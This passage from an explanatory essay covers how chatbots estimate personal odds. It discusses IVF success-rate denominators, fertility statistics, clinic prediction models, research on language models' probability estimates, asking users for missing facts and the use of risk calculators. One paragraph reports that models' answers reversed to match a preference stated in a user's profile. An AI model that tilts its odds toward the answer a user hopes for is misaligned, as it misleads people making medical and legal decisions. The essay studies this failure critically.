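For women aged 38 to 40, the first three rates are based on the same births, about 7,400 of them. That is 23.3% of the 31,834 intended retrievals, 26.4% of the 28,140 actual retrievals and 40.2% of the 18,434 transfers. A woman deciding whether to start treatment needs the first figure, because her cycle may stop early. The third is more relevant to a woman who already has an embryo ready for transfer. Among women under 35, the rate per transfer was lower than the rate per retrieval, because one retrieval can produce several embryos and there were more transfers than retrievals.

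The fourth row covers women who had never had IVF before. In the 38–40 group, these new patients averaged 1.4 intended retrievals, and 35.2% had a baby. That percentage includes women who stopped after one failed attempt, so it isn't the chance for someone determined to keep trying. Even the rate per intended retrieval may be slightly low for a woman who has just turned 38, because it falls from 36.3% to 23.3% between two neighbouring age bands and she is at the younger end of hers.

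The choice of denominator can affect how clinics behave. According to MDedge, the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), whose member clinics report their results each year, moved in 2016 towards cumulative births per cycle started. It did so partly because emphasising births per transfer could pressure doctors to transfer several embryos at once, which makes twins more likely.

Other differences in definition can mislead a patient even more. CDC also reports that 28.0% of cycles among women over 40 led to a birth, while the table gives 7.9% per intended retrieval. The higher figure includes donor eggs, which mostly come from women in their twenties or early thirties, and leaves out cycles meant only to freeze eggs or embryos. A chatbot that quoted 28% to a woman of 42 planning to use her own eggs would greatly overstate her chances.

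A pregnancy rate is also higher than a birth rate, and the difference grows with age. In CDC's report, about 82% of clinical pregnancies (those confirmed by ultrasound) ended in a live birth. SART's *National Summary Report 2023* (2025) gives miscarriage rates after a first transfer of 12.6% for women under 35 and 27.6% for those over 42, according to a summary by the RRM Academy, which promotes an alternative to IVF.

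The same summary gives three success rates for women under 35. The first transfer led to a baby in 39.4% of intended egg retrievals, and all transfers together did in 53.2%. Among new patients, 68.2% had a baby while SART followed them. For women over 42, the figures were 3.7%, 4.1% and 7.5%, so repeated treatment adds far more percentage points for the younger group.

National totals can produce a success rate that doesn't apply to any patient, because they can include cycles in which nobody intended to transfer an embryo that year. According to ASRM, 97,549 of the 449,772 US cycles in 2024 ended in a live birth, or 22%. In CDC's 2021 data, 41% of the 413,776 cycles were for freezing eggs or embryos. The 91,906 live births that year equaled 22% of all cycles, but 37% of the cycles that aimed at a transfer. A chatbot with the latest press release but no definitions could easily report 22%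 as the success rate of IVF.

International comparisons have similar problems. The British regulator, the HFEA, reports a preliminary 2024 rate of 38% for patients aged 18 to 34, against 49.1% in the American table for women under 35. But the British figure is per embryo, so a transfer of two embryos counts twice. It also excludes treatments with genetic testing of embryos, which American clinics used in nearly half of transfers for women under 35. Because of these differences, the 11-point gap is not evidence that American clinics are better. The HFEA also changed its measure for this report, combining fresh and frozen transfers and using the patient's age at egg collection, so a language model that repeats a rate from an older report may be giving a different measure.

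### One in three after 35

A well-known statistic about natural conception is that one in three women aged 35 to 39 will not be pregnant after a year of trying. People who repeated it seldom mentioned that it came from women who lived long before antibiotics and modern medicine. In 2013 the psychologist Jean Twenge, writing in *The Atlantic*, traced it to a 2004 paper in *Human Reproduction*, which drew on French birth records from 1670 to 1830.

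More recent studies are more encouraging. David Dunson and colleagues estimated in 2004 that 82% of European women aged 35 to 39 would conceive within a year if they had sex at least twice a week. Kenneth Rothman and colleagues reported in 2013, from a Danish study of 2,820 women, that the figure was 78% for those aged 35 to 40 who timed sex to their fertile days.

The gap may be due more to how the figures were calculated than to the age of the records. The 2004 paper, by the French demographer Henri Leridon, was a computer simulation that counted only conceptions ending in a live birth. It put the chance of such a conception within a year at 66% for a woman who started trying at 35. The European and Danish figures count all pregnancies, including those that later miscarry. If one in five of the pregnancies in Dunson's estimate miscarried, 82% would fall to 66%, ignoring women who conceived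 again within the year. The modern figures also depend on frequent or well-timed sex. When a woman of 37 asks a chatbot about her chances, it should tell her whether the figure is for getting pregnant or having a baby, and what frequency or timing of sex the figure is based on.

### A national model or the clinic's own

Fertility clinics choose between a broad and a narrow comparison group when they select a prediction model. SART built a national model from 121,561 cycles, while individual clinics can build models from their own patients, who are far fewer but more like the clinic's next patient. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026) reviews a comparison of the two on 4,635 patients at six US centres, whose own models used a median of about 1,160 cycles each.

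The local models did better at identifying women who would have a baby. Their median precision-recall AUC was 0.75, against 0.69 for the national model. This measure is high when a model gives high probabilities to most of the women who have a baby and to few of those who don't. Random guessing would score about 0.58 here, the share of the women who had a baby, so the gain is larger than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the two approaches did not differ significantly on the ordinary AUC.

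The clearest difference was in the size of the predictions. The local models gave 11% of patients at least a 75% chance of having a baby, and 81% of them did. The national model gave nobody a chance that high, so the model with about a hundred times as much data would have given some women with excellent prospects a discouraging figure. A thousand local patients, unlike the 12 people in the constructed example, were enough for the closer match to outweigh the smaller sample. Adjusting the national model to each centre's average might have closed part of the gap, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

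Chang rates the evidence as having a moderate risk of bias. Some of the people who ran the comparison had ties to Univfy, the company that sells the clinic-specific reports, and nobody has yet tested prospectively whether the reports help patients. Chang still lists outcome prediction among the tools that clinics could introduce within 12 to 18 months to assist doctors. That seems reasonable for a clinic that checks the predictions against its own results, but the comparison gives little support for using them without that check.

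### Three chatbots and 1,473 patients

A general-purpose chatbot has neither a clinic's records nor a model fitted to them. In *Study of comparative performance of general-purpose LLM-based systems in predicting IVF outcomes*, Dinç, Öz and colleagues (2026) tested how well three chatbots predicted IVF outcomes without either. They used one cycle from each of 1,473 patients treated at a university clinic in Antalya, Turkey, between 2018 and 2022. They wrote a short description of each patient, with details such as her age, weight, hormone levels, previous treatment and cause of infertility. They gave each description to the paid version of ChatGPT and the free versions of DeepSeek and Gemini, and asked for the percentage chance of a clinical pregnancy, among other predictions.

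Of the 1,473 women, 321 (21.8%) became pregnant. The last row of the table shows the score for ignoring the descriptions and giving every patient a 21.8% chance. The squared error is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a pregnancy and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. For that row, it is 0.218 × 0.782, or about 0.170.

| Source of the prediction | AUC | Correct yes-or-no answers | Squared error |
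|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.711 | 78.28% | 0.166 |
| ChatGPT | 0.690 | 72.44% | 0.212 |
| DeepSeek | 0.676 | 67.96% | 0.208 |
| The same answer for everyone ("no", or 21.8%) | 0.5 | 78.21% | 0.170 |

Gemini's yes-or-no answers were right for 1,153 patients, one more than if it had answered "no" for everyone. Its percentages were slightly better than the clinic's average. Those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek were clearly worse, so a patient would have done better with that average. All three chatbots still ranked patients better than chance, so the descriptions did help them tell patients apart.

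Dinç and colleagues also report the average absolute error, which was lowest for ChatGPT, at 0.305. This measure is a poor way to judge probabilities for an outcome that most patients don't have. Telling every woman that her chance was 0% would have given an average error of 0.218, lower than that of all three chatbots.

The comparison with the clinic's average is somewhat unfair to the chatbots because the paper's example prompt doesn't give that average or identify the woman's clinic. Nobody could have known the exact 21.8% before treatment, though a clinic would usually know its rate from earlier years. The prompt also doesn't specify whether "the likelihood of achieving a clinical pregnancy" means per cycle started, per transfer or over several attempts. A chatbot that had learned mainly from rates per transfer could have given these patients percentages that were too high, even if it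 ranked them correctly. We can't confirm this explanation from the paper because it doesn't report the average prediction. The tested chatbots are also older than those in use in late 2026.

A fairer test would give the models the clinic's recent rate, define the outcome, and ask them to adjust the rate for each patient. A patient can do much the same by telling the chatbot her clinic's success rate for women her age and the denominator the clinic used. The chatbot can also ask her for both.

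## Asking for the facts that would change the answer

The 38-year-old woman gave her age, but someone else might type only "what are my chances with IVF?" In the CDC's figures, the birth rate per intended egg retrieval ranges from about 51% to 8% depending on age alone, so the chatbot needs more information before it can give a useful number. Researchers call it context-seeking when a model asks the user for facts before or while it answers. Dozens of facts could bear on the odds of IVF, but few people would answer that many questions.

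### Which question to ask

The chatbot should ask for the fact that could most change the figure or the user's decision. Suppose a treatment works for 30% of younger women and 5% of older women, and half the women who ask about it are in each age group. Half of each group drink coffee, and their chance is one percentage point lower than that of the other half. A woman who would start treatment if her chance were at least 10% asks for her odds without mentioning her age or whether she drinks coffee. The chatbot should ask her age, because that determines whether her chance reaches 10%, regardless of whether she drinks coffee.

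| The chatbot asks about | Figure it can then give | Average distance from the rate for women who match her on both facts | Value of her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17.5% | 12.5 points | 7.5 points |
| coffee | 17% or 18% | 12.5 points | 7.5 points |
| age | 5% or 30% | 0.5 points | 10 points |

The last column values starting treatment at her chance minus 10 points, and declining it at zero. If the chatbot asks nothing, she hears 17.5% and starts, which is worth 7.5 points. If it asks her age, she has a 50% chance of hearing 30% and starting, worth 20 points, and a 50% chance of hearing 5% and declining, worth nothing. The average is 10 points, so asking her age adds 2.5 points. Asking about coffee adds nothing, because she would start treatment whether she heard 17% or 18%.

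This is a standard calculation in decision theory, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a rule for language models. For each possible question, the model works out:

(average value of the best choice after each possible answer) − (value of the best choice now) − (cost of the question to the user)

The model asks the question with the highest result, and answers once no result is above zero. In tests on guessing games, diagnosis, flights and shopping, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relies on the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is and what would follow from it. For personal odds, a published table of rates by age would be a safer guide than those estimates to whether age matters.

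The value of a question also depends on who is asking. If 99% of the women who asked were in the younger group, the age question would be worth only 0.05 points, because the chatbot could nearly always guess the answer. A woman who would start treatment at any chance above 3% doesn't need the age question to decide, though she may still want to know what to expect. For a younger woman who wants a chance of at least 30%, the decision depends on whether she drinks coffee, since her chance is 29.5% if she does and 30.5% if she doesn't. When people have no such threshold, the chatbot can only judge a question by how much the answer would change the estimated chance.

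### Answering first, or giving several figures

Asking isn't always better than answering right away. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule with simulated users in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. When those users could easily correct a wrong answer, asking first often didn't help. In a household planning task, following the rule also satisfied about 6 percentage points more of the users' preferences than always asking did. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so more reasoning doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will notice missing information.

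Mistakes in personal odds are unusually hard for users to correct. A traveller notices a ticket to the wrong city, but an older woman who reads "your chance is 30%" can't tell that the figure applies to younger women.

A chatbot can avoid a further exchange by giving several figures side by side, such as "about 30% for the younger group and 5% for the older", so that the user can find her own. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) mentions AQuA, a system for questions about images, which makes a similar choice between inferring what the user means, listing the possibilities and asking. Listing works well when the answer depends on one or two facts that the user knows and that have few possible values. With five yes-or-no facts there would be 32 figures, so the chatbot would do better to ask.

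A model should give a single figure immediately when no missing fact would change it much, or when the user wants to know about a group rather than herself. It can be hard to tell which she wants.

### Normal ranges for liver tests

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above search results, had answered "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with a mass of numbers that did not account for the reader's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Google then removed the summaries for that query and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced summaries, and Google said it was reviewing those too.

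In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, Google said its clinicians had found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Google added that it makes broad improvements where summaries miss context.

Google's defence and the *Guardian*'s complaint can both be right. A normal range describes a reference class, usually by covering the middle 95% of results from healthy people. It can be accurate for the people the laboratory tested but misleading for a reader of another age or sex. Many people who type the query presumably have their own results in front of them, even though it looks like a request for general knowledge. A search summary could have given separate ranges for men and women, or told readers to use the range printed on their own report.

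More context would not have fixed every problem with the summaries. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that they didn't warn people with serious liver disease that their results can be normal. In November 2026, Liver UK joined Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and other charities in asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information (Liver UK, 2026).

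### Clear questions with a missing fact

Better wording doesn't help when only the user knows the missing fact. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What should I take for a headache?" The question is clear, but the answer changes if the person is pregnant, has liver disease or takes a blood thinner.

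One study hid about half of each patient's symptoms in 1,034 synthetic records and asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to name the diagnosis. The models got the exact diagnosis right in at most 11% of cases, whether they answered directly or rephrased the question first. Always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%. When a separate program asked follow-up questions and gave the models the answers, they scored between 58% and 71%.

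Those figures probably exaggerate how much asking helps, because the program also used a map of diseases and symptoms to narrow the candidates, and the simulated patients answered from the full record. On the easier task of naming the right broad category of illness, the models improved from 75–84% to 89–91%. In a second test, on whether a food was safe for someone with an undisclosed health condition, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 42 of 186 unsafe foods without the questions and 6 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's misses rose from 5 to 26 with the questions.

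Two years ago, chatbots seldom asked for the facts that would change their answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians grade 888 replies from four chatbots, nearly all given in late 2024. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history, which the physicians counted only where it made the reply worse. One reply about getting pregnant with low fertility did not account for the woman's age or how long she had been trying. All four chatbots gave poor answers about bleeding in pregnancy, where the possible causes depend on how far along the woman is.

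*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) suggests that these failures occur because models learn mainly from cases written up in full, so they get little practice at noticing what is absent. Newer models did better in that study, and other tests from 2026 also show progress. In *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how well models sort patient safety reports, the leading closed models asked roughly one question per case when a fact was missing. Models specialised for medicine almost never asked. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, usually asked four or more questions but rarely asked for the missing fact.

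Results from open conversation are less reassuring. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested models on 50 health conversations with half of the user's last message removed. Claude Opus 4.8 still gave a confident answer in 6% of them, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. These rates are rough because there were only 50 cases, and they varied with who judged the replies. These studies show whether models notice missing information. None of them scored stated probabilities, so they don't show how much the models' probability estimates improve once the information is supplied.

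### How people respond to questions

Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) built a chatbot that asks users questions, and tested it with people who had health questions of their own. *Towards Better Health Conversations* reports four studies with 163 participants in all. In the first, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One said it was like talking to a doctor.

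The second study went less well. The chatbot put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one participant in ten answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The team therefore moved the answer into a separate column, where it stayed visible beside the conversation while the chatbot asked for more information.

In the last study, 130 people used both the tuned model and the model it was built from, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. The tuned model asked a specific question in its first reply in 88% of the conversations that participants shared, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants rated the tuned model more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they had no clear preference when asked which they would choose for a future topic.

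The two chatbots also had different layouts, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the questions. More importantly for anyone who wants odds, Sayres and colleagues measured what people thought of the conversation, not whether the information was right. A chatbot that asked five thoughtful questions, ignored the replies and gave everyone the same 25% might still seem well tailored.

### Details that should not count

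The opposite failure is to use a fact that is irrelevant to the question. This is becoming easier as chatbots remember past conversations and OpenAI's ChatGPT Health connects to medical records and wearable devices. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models questions whose answers didn't depend on who was asking, with and without a profile of the user. They scored each model from 0 to 100, where 100 meant no needless references to the profile. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.

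Many of these references would only irritate the user. But accuracy on standard test questions also fell by up to 4.3%, so irrelevant details can change the answer. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's asthma might lower its estimate of his odds of recovering a rental deposit in court. A chatbot should decide whether to use a fact the same way it decides whether to ask about one, by checking whether the rate of the outcome differs between people who have the attribute and people who don't.

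Having the models first consider whether they needed the personal information removed much of the problem. With this check, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 16 to 91 in the version of the test that included both a profile and past conversations. The check worked less well against the tendency to side with the user. In one test, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in the profile, and 95% of the answers reversed with it. This is worrying when people ask for odds, because those who ask about IVF or a lawsuit usually make clear which answer they hope for.

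Even relevant context can mislead a model. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that more information about patients settled some doubts, particularly about the procedure a doctor had prescribed, but also led models to new conclusions that the information didn't support.

### Time, privacy and answers nobody has

Questions take time, and the user may leave before the chatbot has finished asking. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that 55% consisted of a single exchange. Many of these users may have left because they had got what they wanted, but a chatbot still can't count on a second message from the user. The safest first reply therefore gives a figure, names the group it describes, and asks the one question whose answer could change the figure most. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified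 Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) proposes training assistants to keep their questions within the amount of effort that users choose to make.

Asking also intrudes on privacy, which is a good reason not to ask about anything that would barely change the figure. A chatbot can often ask for less detail, such as an age band instead of a date of birth. It can also show the figures for different groups side by side, so that people can find their own without disclosing anything. This may matter to someone whose odds depend on a past abortion or a criminal record.

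Some people don't know the answer. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test with simulated patients, models often failed to follow up when a reply was uncertain. A chatbot shouldn't treat "I don't know" as "normal". Suppose that a third of untested women aged 38 have few eggs left and a 15% chance of a baby from one cycle, while the other two thirds have a 30% chance. The chatbot should give a woman who hasn't had the test the weighted average, 1/3 × 15% + 2/3 × 30% = 25%, rather than assume a normal result and tell her 30%. It can also tell her that a test would change her figure to 15% or 30%. If she would go ahead at either, she doesn't need the result to decide.

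## Producing the figure: recalled, estimated, looked up or calculated

Once the 38-year-old woman has answered the chatbot's questions, it can get a number for her in four ways. It can recall a birth rate from its training text. It can estimate one by combining what it has learned about age and fertility into a figure that no source contains. It can look up a table on the web or in a database. Or it can enter her details into a risk calculator, a formula or points score that researchers derived from the recorded outcomes of many patients.

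Each method can go wrong in a different way. A recalled rate may be years old, or may be for births per transfer when she needs births per cycle started. An estimate may not match the rate in any real group. When the model searches, it can find the right table and take the wrong row from it. A calculator gives a precise answer even if someone enters a wrong fact or its makers never studied patients like her.

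Outside observers can't easily tell whether a model recalled a figure or estimated it, and the model may not be able to distinguish the two either. Researchers need unpublished rates to test estimation alone.

### Estimating what nobody has published

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) derives 178 statistics of this kind from three datasets: 74 from NHANES, a US health survey that includes physical examinations; 61 from PitchBook, a database on company finance; and 43 from job listings on the employment site Glassdoor. Nineteen, such as the average weight of US adults, describe a whole dataset. The other 159 describe subgroups defined by one, two or three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Few such combinations are likely to appear in any training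 text, but a model that has learned how diabetes relates to weight can still work out an estimate.

Each model had to answer with a probability distribution over the possible values. The centre served as its estimate, and the width showed its confidence. For comparison, the team drew five people, companies or jobs at random from the same subgroup and estimated the statistic from those five. Most models had average errors no smaller than those of the five-draw estimates, so their answers were about as informative as five data points.

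Five data points are too few for a precise estimate. If 25% of a group have some outcome, applying the team's method for proportions to five random members gives an estimate that is off by about 12 percentage points on average.

Estimates were also more useful for some subjects than for others. The table shows how often o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, came closer to the truth than a random sample did.

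| Dataset | Closer than 5 data points | Closer than 30 data points |
|---|---|---|
| NHANES (health) | 74% | 38% |
| PitchBook (company finance) | 51% | 51% |
| Glassdoor (jobs) | 37% | 9% |

The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Narrower distributions tended to go with smaller errors on the health questions, but not reliably on the other two datasets. All the models tended to guess too high. Changing the instructions, the reasoning effort or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

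The estimates were more useful when combined with data. When the team added five data points to o4-mini's estimate, the result beat the same five points alone about 70% of the time in each dataset. A model's guess could therefore replace the broad group's rate in partial pooling, as long as it gets little weight. If a model guesses 20% and the guess counts as five people, one of those five has the outcome. Adding a group of 12 in which 5 have the outcome gives 6 in 17, or 35%.

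The other models in the test were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Llama 3. The smaller Llama's unit errors were so severe that the team left it out of the accuracy results. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer ones.

### Naming the population

Someone who asks for her odds wants the probability of an event. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested language models' estimates of such probabilities on US Census data in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. The main task was to use ten facts about a person, such as age, sex and place of birth, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They ran 17 models on data from 160,000 people and obtained probabilities in two ways. In the multiple-choice form, they recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter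 as the next piece of text. In the numeric form, they asked the model for a probability between 0 and 1.

In the multiple-choice form, instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests as chatbots do, were overconfident. Their scores clustered near 0 and 1 even when the facts left the answer uncertain. Base models, which lack that training, gave scores too close to 50%. Asking for a number improved calibration for most of the instruction-tuned models but slightly worsened discrimination. For three of them, the table shows the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, in percentage points.

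| Model | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, asked for a number | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 | 25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

A standard statistical model trained on 1.5 million other people from the survey had a gap of almost zero and an AUC of 0.90. GPT-4o mini's 5-point gap did not carry over to other questions. The same model had a 24-point gap in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*. Even within the Census study, the best-calibrated model varied by task, so a good result on incomes is weak evidence about a model's odds for anything else.

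Cruz and colleagues stated in every prompt in the Census study that the person had answered a survey of US residents in 2018. They did this because one score can't in general be calibrated to different populations at once. Suppose that 30% of people who fit some description earn more than $50,000 in one country, and 60% do in another. If the prompt omits the country, the model has to give everyone with that description the same figure. An answer of 30% would be wrong in the second country, and 45% would be wrong in both.

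A user who asks "what are my chances of earning over $50,000?" hasn't specified a population, so the chatbot has to ask for one or state the one it assumed. Telling the model the source and period of the data also seems to help. Liu and McDuff (2024), in *Evaluating and enhancing probabilistic reasoning in language models*, describe tests with real health, finance and climate data. Models judged more accurately where a value fell in a population when the prompt included these details.

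Naming the population doesn't make the scores equally accurate for everyone in it. In the Census study's worst case, Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 17 points lower on average than Asian people who were equally likely to have a high income.

### Worse than the overall average

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, extended this kind of test to ten sources of US statistics, including NHANES and the Census. In their example, a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29 asks for the baseline probability that she has diabetes. In the harder tasks, the model had to give the rate for people who shared two to five such facts. A score of 0 meant the answers were no better than a crude guess, such as 50% for everyone, and 100 meant they were statistically indistinguishable from the survey's.

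GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open-weight models, but both scored below 46, the score a forecaster would get by ignoring the personal facts and giving everyone the overall rate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek likewise did worse at predicting IVF outcomes than the clinic's average would have. Both comparisons are a little unfair because nobody told the models the averages. But a chatbot can often look up an overall rate, and these results are a good reason to do so before estimating.

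Looking up the rate for a detailed combination of facts is harder. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 of the tasks both with and without web search. Plečko and colleagues leave the reason open, but a likely cause is that they had calculated the correct answers from individual survey records, so no web page listed them. A search can find the diabetes rate for women in their forties, but probably not the rate for women of 45 with a particular weight and smoking history. To get that rate, the chatbot has to adjust the published one or find a calculator.

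### The same few numbers

Estimated probabilities also cluster on a few values. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave two models the records of 3,228 intensive-care patients and asked for each patient's risk of dying in hospital. With reasoning switched off, seven values made up 75.3% of the estimates from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86.5% of those from the smaller Qwen3-14B. The most common value made up 37% of gpt-oss-120b's estimates.

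Patients given the same figure can't be ranked by risk, although their risks may differ a good deal. A model that answers 20% for everyone whose risk is between 15% and 25% may be well calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish a patient at 15% from one at 25%. Clustering can also mislead someone who changes one detail to see what difference it makes. If she tells the chatbot that she has stopped smoking and it repeats "20%", she may conclude that stopping made no difference to her risk.

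The models had finer information than their written answers showed. When the team instead read the probability that gpt-oss-120b gave to the answer "yes", they found 1,375 different values, compared with 55 for the written estimates. But this method worked only with reasoning off. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, it gave at least 99.98% to one outcome or the other for every patient. In 72% of cases its reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer was then almost certain to match.

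Developers can train a model to give finer estimates. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, have the model assign a probability to each bin, and take the weighted average. If a model gives 60% to a bin centred on 15% and 40% to one centred on 25%, its estimate is 19%. However, much of the training data came from people's judgements of how plausible a sentence was and from other models' estimates. An answer of 19% is therefore more precise than 20%, but nobody has shown that it is closer to how often things happen to people, so a rounded figure from a good table is better than a more precise guess.

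### When a calculator should take over

According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), developers built the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator from data on 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, and it uses 21 facts known before surgery. Because the hospitals recorded what happened to those patients, researchers could compare the calculator's predictions with actual deaths and complications. A chatbot's own estimate for the same operation usually hasn't been checked this way.

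Chatbots also make far fewer mistakes when they pass the calculation to a dedicated tool. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which task-specific calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for systems that used GPT models. Letting the models search for documents or write their own code improved accuracy less.

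*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why writing code isn't enough. It compares several ways of doing medical calculations with Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model. The table covers the 440 cases that had a verified calculator.

| Source of the formula | Source of the patient's values | Who calculates | Correct |
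|---|---|---|---|
| the model's memory | the model reads the patient's note | code written by the model | 58% |
| the prompt | the prompt | the model | 91% |
| the prompt | the prompt | code written by the model | 99% |
| a verified calculator | the model reads the patient's note | the calculator | 98% |
| a verified calculator | the prompt | the calculator | 100% |

In the first and fourth rows, the model had to find the patient's values itself, and a verified calculator raised accuracy from 58% to 98%. So most of the first row's errors seem to come from not knowing the right formula and inputs, which code can't fix. These 440 cases involved laboratory values, body measurements and dates, but no points-based risk scores. Across all 1,100 cases, which included such scores, code written from memory was right 45% of the time, compared with 91% when the prompt supplied the formula and the values.

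A chatbot can also recall an outdated formula. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had concerns about 16 of the 55 formulas in the test set, and current guidelines had replaced four of them. For example, the 2024 PREVENT equations replaced an older formula for heart disease risk. A chatbot that uses the older formula can do the arithmetic correctly and still give the patient an outdated risk estimate.

### Choosing the calculator and filling it in

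A person who asks for her odds won't usually name a calculator, so the model has to choose one. In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks with deliberately vague requests. The models had to decide which calculators to use, find the patient's data in a hospital database and work out the results. They could also search the web and run code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose about two thirds of the required calculators, and 34% of its results were numerically correct. It ran code about four times per task but made only eight searches per 100 tasks, so it mostly relied on remembered formulas. GPT-5 averaged only 0.06 code runs per task, so a user can't assume that a chatbot has used the tools available to it.

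Newer models use a risk calculator very accurately when someone else has chosen it. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the calculator, a list of the facts the calculator needs and a simulated doctor who could answer questions. The model put 99.6% of 1,200 synthetic emergency patients in the right risk category. The experiment doesn't show how often the model would pick the right calculator from a vague request.

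Missing facts cause a different error. When Vera Zúñiga had the software treat every fact missing from the notes as normal, it put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. The remedy was to record those facts as unknown, have ordinary code calculate every score still possible, and request missing facts only if those scores fell in more than one risk category. On the HEART score for chest pain, for example, 0 to 3 points is low risk and 4 to 6 is moderate. A patient with 2 points and no result for troponin, a blood test worth up to 2 points, could end up with 2 to 4 points, so the software requests the result. It doesn't need the result for a patient with 0 points, who stays at low risk whatever the test shows. This method cut the share of patients in too low a category to 0.1%, with about half as many questions as requesting every missing fact.

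A calculator may also be the wrong one for the person or the question. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn published research into 2,164 calculators and then choose among them. This raised its accuracy on 350 exam-style questions from 41% to 88%. It did less well on real emergency notes. Doctors reviewed 80 pairings of a patient with a calculator and judged about one in ten of the patients ineligible for the calculator. Among the rest, they rated 52% of the calculations fully correct and 29% partly correct.

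Jin and colleagues also compared their calculators with GPT-4's unaided predictions of deaths in hospital. Of the 604 calculators they could compare, 113 had a higher AUC than GPT-4 alone. The test put the calculators at a disadvantage, because many predict something else, such as death within four years, and most applied to fewer than 100 of the patients. It therefore gives only limited support for trusting the model's own estimate, but it does show that a published formula isn't automatically better than a guess when the formula was designed to predict a different outcome.

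A calculator should therefore replace the model's estimate if it predicts the outcome the user asked about, if researchers have checked it on people like her, and if she can supply most of the inputs. If no calculator qualifies, a current table for a broader group is the next best choice. The chatbot should make an unaided estimate only when it can find neither, and should then give a wide range. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend a similar order for medical calculations, in which the model uses a verified calculator if one exists, writes code if none does, and gives no answer if neither is trustworthy.

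### Telling the user where the number came from

The model should state whether it recalled, estimated, looked up or calculated the figure, because the user has to check each kind differently. The wordings below are for the 38-year-old woman. The looked-up rate comes from the CDC, and the other figures are invented.

| Route | What the chatbot could tell her | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | "I remember a rate of about 25% per cycle for women your age, but I haven't checked it." | whether a current source agrees |
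| Estimated | "I found no published rate for women with your history. My rough guess is 15% to 35%." | whether her clinic has data on similar patients |
| Looked up | "In US data on egg retrievals begun in 2020, 23.3% of those intended at ages 38 to 40 led to a birth." | the year, age band and denominator |
| Calculated | "Your clinic's calculator gives 28% for a first cycle at 38. I assumed a normal egg count." | the inputs, and whom the calculator is for |

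The software that runs a chatbot can reliably label a figure as looked up or calculated, because it has a record of every search and every use of a calculator. It has no such record to show whether a figure was recalled or estimated. If it's uncertain whether a figure is a recalled published rate, the model should label it an estimate. A guess with a link added afterwards counts as a looked-up rate only if the linked page contains that number for that group.

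## Checking whether the statistic transfers: legal and financial odds

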